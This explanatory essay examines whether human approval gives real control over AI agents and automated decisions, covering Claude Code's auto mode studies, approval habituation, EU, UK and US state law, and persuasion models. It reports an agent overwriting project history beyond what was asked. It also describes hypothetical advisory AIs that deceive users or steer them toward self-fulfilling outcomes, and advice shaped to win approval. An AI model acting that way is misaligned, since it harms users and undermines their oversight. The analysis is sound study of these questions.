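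In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked Claude Code to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would have known that she hadn't meant this, but the study's testers had no such knowledge because the project wasn't theirs. The study may therefore understate how much users can add when the question is what they wanted.

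Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, however. If people choose manual approval for riskier work, some of the gap would exist even if both methods were equally safe.

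### What other studies of approval show

Independent experiments have found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

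| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, people asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The studies define bad actions differently. Yan's unwanted actions weren't always harmful, and 88% of the people asked about every action were happy for the assistant to phone the airport. But the testers' command, the only one the researchers described as clearly dangerous, was the one people stopped least often, probably because it was rare. Someone who has already refused three requests has more reason to read the next one than someone who has seen 50 harmless ones.

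Yan found no sign that removing routine requests helped keep people alert. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These people stopped 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who had to answer all 18 requests.

Reviewers also seem to change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also left about a fifth fewer comments on the code in their last reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents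 received updates during the study, and if their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable.

Developers' own accounts suggest that attention to permission requests also declines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were.

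Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its commands. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reviewer can reread code after the agent has written it, but has to judge a command by predicting what it will do. Approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible, so the 61% isn't an error rate.

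Users who approve most requests may still be supervising the agent. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted more often. Watching and correcting works well for faulty code, which the agent can rewrite, but it is a poor substitute for approval when a command can do damage before the user can step in.

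### Who sets the default now

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still described asking for every approval as "a safe default". On 14 August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without any check. Commands and most other actions go to an automated check, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them. If the check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

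Auto mode reverses the default. Under manual approval, a command didn't run until the user agreed to it, but now it runs unless the check blocks it, and she may never see it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

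Many users had already abandoned the old default. By June 2026, about half of those using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode adds checks where there were few or none. While it is on, it also ignores their broadest rules, replacing their own choice with Anthropic's judgement.

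A user can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an organisation's administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off for everyone. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time message asking whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic sets the default for everyone else. It also wrote the check's fixed instructions and the starting list of more than twenty kinds of action to block. Users can edit the list, but the pension evidence suggests that many will leave it as it is, especially if they don't know what to change.

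Anthropic has good reasons for this default, but it also benefits commercially. It reports that developers at its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which makes the product more attractive whether or not it is safer. Anthropic now supplies the agent, the model that checks it and the main evidence that the check works. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and developers may well be more careful in those reviews than the testers were.

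Letting users write the rules may not solve the problem. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, they chose whether the assistant could always act, never act or act only after asking. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and answered every request. This comparison is imperfect because people with rules saw only the kinds of action they had asked to see. But they also stopped fewer unwanted actions overall (40% compared with 60%), and felt about as much in control as everyone else.

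## Legal tests of whether a person really decided

Laws on automated decisions often give people rights only when nobody took a real part in the decision. If software alone rejects a job applicant, the applicant may be entitled to an explanation or a review by a person. An employer can try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve each rejection. Courts and regulators therefore have to determine whether that employee really made the decision.

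Suppose a man applies to be a warehouse supervisor. Software compares his application with the job description and gives him a match score of 41 out of 100. A recruiter, who has the authority to interview anyone, sees the score and rejects him ten seconds later without opening his CV. Her speed suggests she relied on the score, but it doesn't prove the score changed the outcome. If she had opened the CV, she might have rejected him just as quickly for lacking a forklift licence.

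### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to step in.

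In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would have exempted the employer because a recruiter clicked the button. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies an automated profile without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The recruiter has the authority, but she considered only the score, so her rejection is probably an automated decision.

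In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice looked at the score instead of the person who used it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

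The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because the bank made the lending decision, and the woman couldn't have got an explanation from the bank, which hadn't calculated the score.

An outside company that supplied the match score may therefore have made an automated decision when its software produced the score of 41, before the recruiter saw anything. The same reasoning would probably apply to an employer that runs the software itself.

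The "draws strongly" test comes closer to measuring influence than the 2018 guidelines do, because it concerns the score's effect on the outcome. But the court didn't say how strong that effect must be, and the evidence before it was the rate at which decisions agreed with the scores. That rate doesn't show how much the scores influenced the decisions, because loan officers who had never seen them might have refused many of the same people.

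### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and replaced it in February 2026 with rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's health or performance at work. A match score is a form of profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

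Whether a person really decided matters less than before, because the new rules allow most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. The employer must tell the applicant about the decision, let him respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if he asks. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

In its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old rules, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Privacy International says Home Office caseworkers may fail to meet this standard when they use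 IPIC.

The recruiter would very likely fail this test too, since she didn't weigh the score against anything else. The instruction to consider how far profiling produced the decision concerns influence, but most of what the ICO asks for is procedural. The ICO is right to also ask whether reviewers can show how they reached their decisions, because routine agreement may only mean that the system is accurate.

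### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, still applies to a system when a person approves its output. The article covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that evaluates job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

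These duties would apply to the match score whether the recruiter took ten seconds or an hour. A rushed rejection wouldn't prove a breach, though it might lead a regulator to ask what training she had and how many applications she was expected to get through.

Article 14 thus regulates the conditions for a good decision without testing what influenced any particular one. Being aware of a bias may not be enough to resist it. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, warning people about the bias didn't significantly reduce its effect on their views.

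The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### California and Colorado

Two American states have rules due to take effect on 1 January 2027 that differ widely on when a person counts as having really made a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, compares them.

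California's rules apply only if technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

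The recruiter fails the second part, so the rules would cover her employer's tool, provided the employer is large enough or handles enough personal data. A covered business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain how the technology works, and let people either opt out or appeal to a human. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that whoever hears the appeal must be able to analyse the output and know how to interpret it. But employers don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The applicant might therefore get an explanation but be unable to appeal.

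Colorado's law covers technology whose output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Unlike California's law, it applies to organisations of any size. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms the January start date and explains that the statute required the office to write detailed rules before then.

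The Attorney General adopted those rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that an output influenced the decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

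- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out that review.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

One example in the rules is close to the recruiter's case. A hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees a score for each. The rules presume that the score influenced the manager, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. The recruiter looked at nothing else either, so Colorado's law would cover the match score.

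The employer would then have 30 days to send the applicant a disclosure explaining the tool's role. If the applicant asked for a human review, the employer would have to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review.

For now, these duties are hard to enforce. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, organisations get 60 days to fix a violation, and applicants get no new right to sue. Elon Musk's company xAI has also challenged the law, with the federal government's support. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April, bars the Attorney General from starting an investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The order also covers any law that replaced the original in the same legislative session,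 as the current law did. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make its request. Because the order protects violations from this period even after enforcement begins, an employer that ignores the rules in early January may never face a penalty for it.

### Objections to Colorado's presumption

Business groups wanted a narrower law from the start. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, argued that the state should regulate only wholly automated decisions. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, pointed out that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. CTA, another technology trade group, asked for an exemption whenever a person with the authority to override a tool's output has independently reviewed it. SIFMA (2026) made a similar request for the finance industry.

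The US Chamber of Commerce objected more fundamentally to an October draft, which presumed that the output had influenced the decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the software for independent reasons would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and give employers less reason to pay for human review.

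The first part of this objection is correct, since the Dane County bail judge matched about 70% of recommendations without seeing them. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output triggers the presumption. But a decision that contradicts the output still helps the employer, even though it is also weak evidence. Suppose a manager means to offer a new employee $70,000, sees that the software recommends $60,000, and offers $66,000. The offer differs from the recommendation, but the software has still cost the employee $4,000. Employers might also encourage a few overrides just to have them on file.

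The claim about human review is less convincing, because a documented review rebuts the presumption. Crenshaw acknowledged that even the October draft allowed this rebuttal.

The Chamber itself proposed relying on the reviewer's authority, understanding of the subject, independent review and ability to reject the result. These factors don't measure influence either. The people who tested Anthropic's coding agent could reject any request but still approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the authority to refuse is poor evidence that someone uses it.

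The case for a presumption is that nobody can prove the score influenced the decision on a single applicant. Suppose the software gives 100 applicants a low score. The recruiter would reject 60 of them without the scores, but rejects 90 with them. If a low score never helps anyone, 30 people lost an interview because of the scores. They are a third of those rejected, so if nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 60, none of the 90 can show that the score probably changed the decision in their case. A law that required such proof would protect none of them, while a presumption that the employer couldn't rebut would protect all 90, including the 60 she would have rejected anyway. Business groups mostly object to the cost of covering those 60.

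It also makes sense to put the burden of proof on the employer, because only the employer can record what its recruiters read and for how long.

Campaigners thought the rules were too weak. In July the privacy group EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the state to close loopholes in the statute. In October they called the draft rules a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of them would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility. The possibility of rebuttal partly supports this worry. An employer could have its recruiters open every CV for a minute and tick a box, and would then have a record of a review even if the review affected nothing.

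### Whether the tests measure influence

Three versions of the recruiter's decision show that the procedure she follows can be a poor guide to how much the score influences her. In the first, she rejects the applicant on the score alone. In the second, she opens the CV, sees that he has no forklift licence, which the job requires, and rejects him just as quickly. In the third, she reads the application for ten minutes and finds it borderline, and the score of 41 tips her towards rejection. The legal results are estimates, since no court has ruled on these facts.

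| | Score alone, ten seconds | Missing licence, ten seconds | Careful reading, score tips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Automated | Probably not automated | Depends on what "draws strongly" means |
| UK rules | Automated | Probably not automated | Probably not automated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| California | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
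| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered; employer might rebut | Presumed covered; employer could probably rebut |
| Did the score change the outcome? | Unknown | No | Yes |

The third version is the only one in which the score certainly changed the outcome, and it is also the one in which California's rules, and probably the UK's, protect the applicant least. Colorado's law starts from the right presumption, but the employer could probably rebut it by proving that the recruiter had read the file. SCHUFA might still protect the applicant, depending on how later courts interpret it.

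Colorado's rules would also have to deal with scores that are only part of a formula. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, gave the example of an employer telling a rejected candidate that the software's score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. But equal weights don't mean equal influence. When interviewers give everyone similar scores, the software's score effectively determines who is chosen. Suppose the interviewers give one candidate 7 out of 10 and another 8, while the software gives them 9 and 3. The first candidate wins with an average of 8 to the second's 5.5, although the interviewers preferred the second.

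The law still has good reasons to rely on procedure. An employer can know in advance what it has to do, and an inspector can check whether it did. Procedure can also improve decisions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw fuller information approved far fewer unsafe requests. A rule that requires enough time and information may therefore be worth having even though it can't show what influenced a particular recruiter. The same procedure becomes a problem when it also exempts the employer from having to explain the decision, because an applicant can lose an interview because of a score even when the recruiter considered it carefully.

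An employer could detect the difference between 60 and 90 rejections in the earlier example by hiding the score for a random sample of applicants, but none of these laws requires this.

Colorado's ban on AI in the human review comes closest to such a test, because a second person has to judge the applicant without the software's help. If these reviewers often reversed rejections of people with low scores, that would suggest that the scores had misled the first recruiter. It would not prove it, because the applicants who ask for a review may have the strongest cases, and a reviewer who knows about the first rejection may anchor on that instead.

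## How whoever proposes can steer a person who decides

A reviewer could satisfy all these laws and still have little control over the result. Even if she has plenty of time, reads the whole file, reasons perfectly and is free to say no, someone else may decide which option she can approve or what evidence the file contains. Economists have modeled such situations mathematically, mostly for voters, courts and companies rather than AI. In the best-known models the decider is fully rational, so anchoring, haste or misplaced trust can't explain any control she loses.

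### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied towns where officials propose a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, the town gets a fallback fixed by law, such as last year's budget or no money. Romer and Rosenthal assumed the officials want the largest budget they can get and know how residents will vote.

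The same reasoning applies to a single decider. Suppose a head teacher wants to spend £50,000 on tutoring software, and dislikes going over that amount as much as falling short of it. A supplier, who wants the largest possible sale, offers her one package. If she refuses, the school keeps its old package, which costs £20,000. That is £30,000 less than she wants to spend, so she will accept anything up to £80,000, which is £30,000 more. The supplier proposes £80,000, or a pound less to be safe, and she agrees.

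If the old package had cost £45,000, she would have refused anything above £55,000.

| Cost of the fallback | Most she will accept |
|---|---|
| £0 | £100,000 |
| £20,000 | £80,000 |
| £45,000 | £55,000 |
| £50,000 | £50,000 |

Her right to refuse guarantees only that she ends up no worse off than with the fallback, and at £80,000 she is no better off either. She would accept every such proposal, and would be right to, since each is at least as good as the fallback. Users of coding agents often have a poor fallback too, because refusing a command stops the work.

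Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how large the new one should be. For the same reason, they warned that zero-base budgeting, a popular plan to control American government spending, might backfire. Under this plan, a programme's budget returns to zero unless legislators approve it again. An agency that provides an essential service may get more money when the only alternative is no service.

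Oregon later changed what a school district could spend if voters rejected its budget. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, compares school budget votes before and after the change. Before 1987, a district that lost a vote often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, it could still spend at least as much as the year before. This sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

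In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer can make only one proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the proposer make new proposals after each vote, taking its result into account. The proposer then gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was, even if the legislators see what she is doing. This result requires the legislators' preferences to meet a condition that holds in many settings, including the division of a sum of money.

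A single decider is safer than a voting group because she can reject every proposal and keep the original fallback. A member of a legislature can be outvoted, possibly by a different majority each time. A board that votes on an AI system's proposals may therefore have less protection than one manager with a veto.

### An honest investigation designed to persuade

A proposer can also steer a decider by choosing what information the decider gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge considers both possible mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without more evidence she would acquit everyone.

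The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call. He must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty, but the prosecutor can get more convictions with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent.

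Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation wrongly points to. Among all defendants, 0.3 are guilty and flagged, and 0.7f are innocent and flagged. When the judge sees a flag, the chance of guilt is therefore:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation flags all the guilty defendants and a fraction f of the innocent ones. The judge convicts a flagged defendant only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so 0.7f can be no more than 0.3, and f can be no more than 3/7, or about 43%. The prosecutor chooses exactly 3/7, so the investigation flags 30 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones.

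| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Judge's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty. Each conviction is still reasonable, because a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and in the model she convicts when the chances are equal. If the false-alarm rate were slightly lower, a flagged defendant would be more likely guilty than innocent, and she would convict almost as many people. She follows every recommendation and makes exactly as many correct decisions as she would have made with no investigation.

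The prosecutor gains because he loses nothing by producing evidence of innocence. The judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and clearing 40 people completely makes the case against the other 60 just strong enough to convict. A stricter judge would limit him more. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 75% likely, the same calculation would give a false-alarm rate of 1/7 and 40 convictions.

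The prosecutor's influence also depends on his having to report the test result honestly. If he could report whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him. A rule against lying therefore wouldn't protect her, because he influences her by choosing the test. A company that sells fraud-detection software makes a similar choice when it decides how readily the software flags a claim.

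In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested the model in a laboratory. As the model predicts, people playing the prosecutor used an imprecise test, and those playing the judge followed its results.

### An adviser who knows more

The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but a manager who receives a proposal from a specialist may not know enough to evaluate it at all. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows too little to pick something better, her best choice is to approve what he suggests, which gives him real authority.

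Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions with the help of an adviser who always knows the options. His favourite option is also the best one for her in 80 cases, and in the other 20 it is useless to her but does no harm. Some of the remaining options would be disastrous, so she can't choose blindly. She has time to investigate ten cases, picked at random. In those she chooses the option that is best for her, overruling him in about two, and in the other 90 she accepts his proposal.

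She gets her best option in 82 cases. In Aghion and Tirole's notation, her expected gain before the cost of investigating is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here E is the chance that she is informed (0.1), e is the chance that he is (1), α is the chance that his favourite is also hers (0.8), and B is what her best option is worth. The result is 0.82B. In every 100 decisions, she accepts 18 proposals she would have rejected had she investigated them, but rejecting proposals at random would leave her worse off.

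Suppose another manager investigates every case, and her adviser shares her preference in 98 of 100. She also overrules two proposals, but she gets her best option every time. Both managers accept 98% of their advisers' proposals, although the first lets through 18 that she doesn't want.

Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains real authority when the manager has too much to supervise or must decide quickly. They add that a company may benefit when managers interfere less, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. This benefit may not carry over to AI, since a program may search just as thoroughly even if it is likely to be overruled.

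### When overriding carries a penalty

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager who investigates is free to act on what she finds. The housing official in McLaughlin and Spiess's model is less free, because she faces an extra penalty, twice the ordinary loss, if she wrongly overrides a recommendation to refuse. The penalty lowers her threshold for refusing from a 50% to a 25% chance that refusal is correct.

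Such a recommendation can still be useful. In one of their examples, the official and the software each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the claim is false if they add up to at least 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the official gets 25% of cases wrong on her own. If the software recommends refusal whenever its number is above 0.5, and she faces no penalty, her error rate falls to 12.5%. The same penalty of 2 for wrongly overriding a refusal raises it to about 14%. Even an enormous penalty would raise it only to about 19%, so she would still do better with the software than alone.

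But McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose the software recommends refusing 100 claims and has no information that the official lacks. She puts the chance of a false claim at 30% for half of them and 70% for the rest. On her own, she would pay the first 50 and refuse the others, making about 30 mistakes. With the penalty, she also refuses the 50 she would have paid, and makes about 50 mistakes, all of them honest applicants turned away.

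They propose that the software recommend the penalised option less often and give no recommendation when it is unsure. In these 100 cases, giving no recommendation would bring her back to 30 mistakes. A designer who wanted more refusals could instead recommend refusal in the doubtful cases. Albright found a pattern consistent with a shift in blame in Kentucky's bail reform, which suggests that recommendations can influence real decisions in this way.

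### Shoppers who reject some recommendations

If each recommendation is a little worse than it should be, people might protect themselves by rejecting a few. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) tests this in a simulated market with six sellers, an online platform and an AI shopping agent that chooses products for consumers. The agent puts too much weight on a high position in the list, badges such as "Top Pick" and persuasive descriptions. The platform controls the order and the badges, while the sellers write the descriptions and can pay for a better position. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error what earns them the most.

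Affonso measured the benefit to consumers as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. This benefit was 37.1% lower than in a market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers described them honestly. The simulation then let consumers ignore some of the agent's choices and buy the highest-quality product instead.

| Recommendations ignored | Loss to consumers | Reduction in the loss |
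|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | – |
| 10% | 33.7% | 9% |
| 20% | 29.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 15.1% | 59% |

Affonso concludes that human oversight gives limited protection, and considers 10% to 20% a realistic override rate. But the simulated consumers ignored recommendations at random. Correcting a random tenth of purchases should remove roughly a tenth of the harm, while a shopper who noticed and rejected the worst tenth could do much better. On the other hand, the simulation makes overriding easy, because a consumer who ignores the agent always finds the best product.

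When only the platform learned to exploit the agent, consumers lost 27.0%. When only the sellers did, and the platform still ranked by quality, consumers gained 9.6%, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. The platform, which decided what the agent saw first, had most of the power, although it never recommended anything to a consumer. The percentages are not forecasts, because the agent was a formula rather than a real AI model, with biases based on tests of models from 2025 and earlier.

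### The debate over tool AI

AI safety researchers argued about advice-only systems long before chatbots were in common use. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of very capable AI. He objected that it seemed to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", an argument reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't pursue a goal in the world. It shows the driver a route, which the driver can take or ignore. Karnofsky thought that much more powerful AI might work in the same way.

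Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. A program that can suggest millions of plans needs a rule for choosing which one to show, and that rule can go wrong even if the program never acts. If the rule favours plans that lead to good results, the program may tell the user something false because believing it would lead her to act well. If the rule favours accurate forecasts, the program may choose a forecast that comes true because she believed it. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which ends both the disease and the cost of treating it.

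He also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess computer may choose a move by searching billions of positions, and a biologist may be unable to confirm that a proposed protein will fold as the program predicts. He pointed out that most software doesn't ask for approval, because human advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting it. A car, for example, corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval. Claude Code's move from asking about each command to an automated check is consistent with his argument.

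Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of tool AI to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It adds that a system rewarded for correct answers might steer its users towards asking easy questions.

The economic models support part of each position. The head teacher overspends because the supplier wants a large sale, and the judge convicts innocent people because the prosecutor wants convictions. A system with no stake in the decision would have no reason to exploit either of them, which is Karnofsky's point. But a tool without goals can still serve the goals of the company that built it, as the fraud-detection software might. And training a system to give advice that users approve of gives it a standard for choosing advice that may differ from what is good for them.

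Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain by having a human approve each suggestion. The take-it-or-leave-it model gives a partial answer. A well-informed person with a veto can be sure of doing no worse than the fallback, so approval is worth a lot when the fallback is good and little when it is terrible.

### Choosing, checking and dismissing the adviser

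People often hand decisions to others without losing control of what matters to them. A patient may accept almost everything her doctor recommends, but she chose the doctor, can ask for test results or see another doctor, and can leave if the treatment goes badly. She keeps control of the outcome if the doctor recommends what she would want with full information, and does so partly because she could leave. An observer who counted only her overrides would miss this and conclude that the doctor was in charge.

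This is the best reply to the pessimistic reading of the models, because each model leaves out something such a patient can do.

| Model | Assumption that the reply rejects |
|---|---|
| Romer and Rosenthal | There is only one proposer, and the decider can't improve her fallback |
| Kamenica and Gentzkow | The prosecutor chooses the only investigation |
| Aghion and Tirole | The adviser's interests are fixed, and the manager can't replace him |
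| McLaughlin and Spiess | The official can't change the penalty or the tool |
| Affonso | Consumers can reject a purchase but not choose a different agent |

Suppose the head teacher finds a second supplier, and each earns money only if she picks its package. If one proposes £80,000, the other can win by proposing £75,000, and they keep undercutting each other until one proposes the £50,000 she wanted, which she accepts unchanged. If the same company owns both suppliers, neither has a reason to undercut the other, and she ends up with the £80,000 package again.

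Competition can also produce better information. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) considers a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts who each have a 10% chance of sharing the policymaker's aims and a 90% chance of wanting the policy whatever its effects. With only one expert available, the policymaker makes the right decision 55% of the time. She always decides correctly if both experts must commit in advance to how they will report, and she compares those commitments before choosing one expert to consult. An expert who withheld information would lose her to a rival who offered slightly more.

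Hearing both experts can be worse than choosing one, because neither then has to be more informative than the other to be heard. In this example, a policymaker who hears both could be right only about 60% of the time. And if the experts are certain to want the same thing, she may gain nothing by choosing between them. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, also found that competition between persuaders doesn't always reveal more information. In Wu and Ye's experiment, however, two competing senders who spoke one after the other revealed more in total than a single sender.

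*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user with several competing AI advisers can do about as well as she would with one that fully shares her goals, even if none of them does. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' goals comes close to her own.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 8. A's sponsor adds 4 to the value of A, so its system rates A at 10 and B at 8. B's sponsor adds 4 to the value of B, so its system rates A at 6 and B at 12. The average ratings are 8 for A and 10 for B, which puts B ahead by 2, the same as the true difference. The biases cancel because each company favours its own drug. They wouldn't cancel if B's maker had no system, or if every system favoured prescribing a drug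 to a patient who needed none.

In one version of the model, the doctor can use only the system that serves her best instead of calculating this average herself. Competition to be chosen pushes the systems to serve her well, but she must be able to work out how well each would serve her on average. Collina and colleagues also tested their condition on survey data and found that a weighted mix of language models' opinions matched people's opinions better than any single model did. This suggests that the condition is easier to meet than aligning one model, but it isn't evidence that real companies compete as the theory requires.

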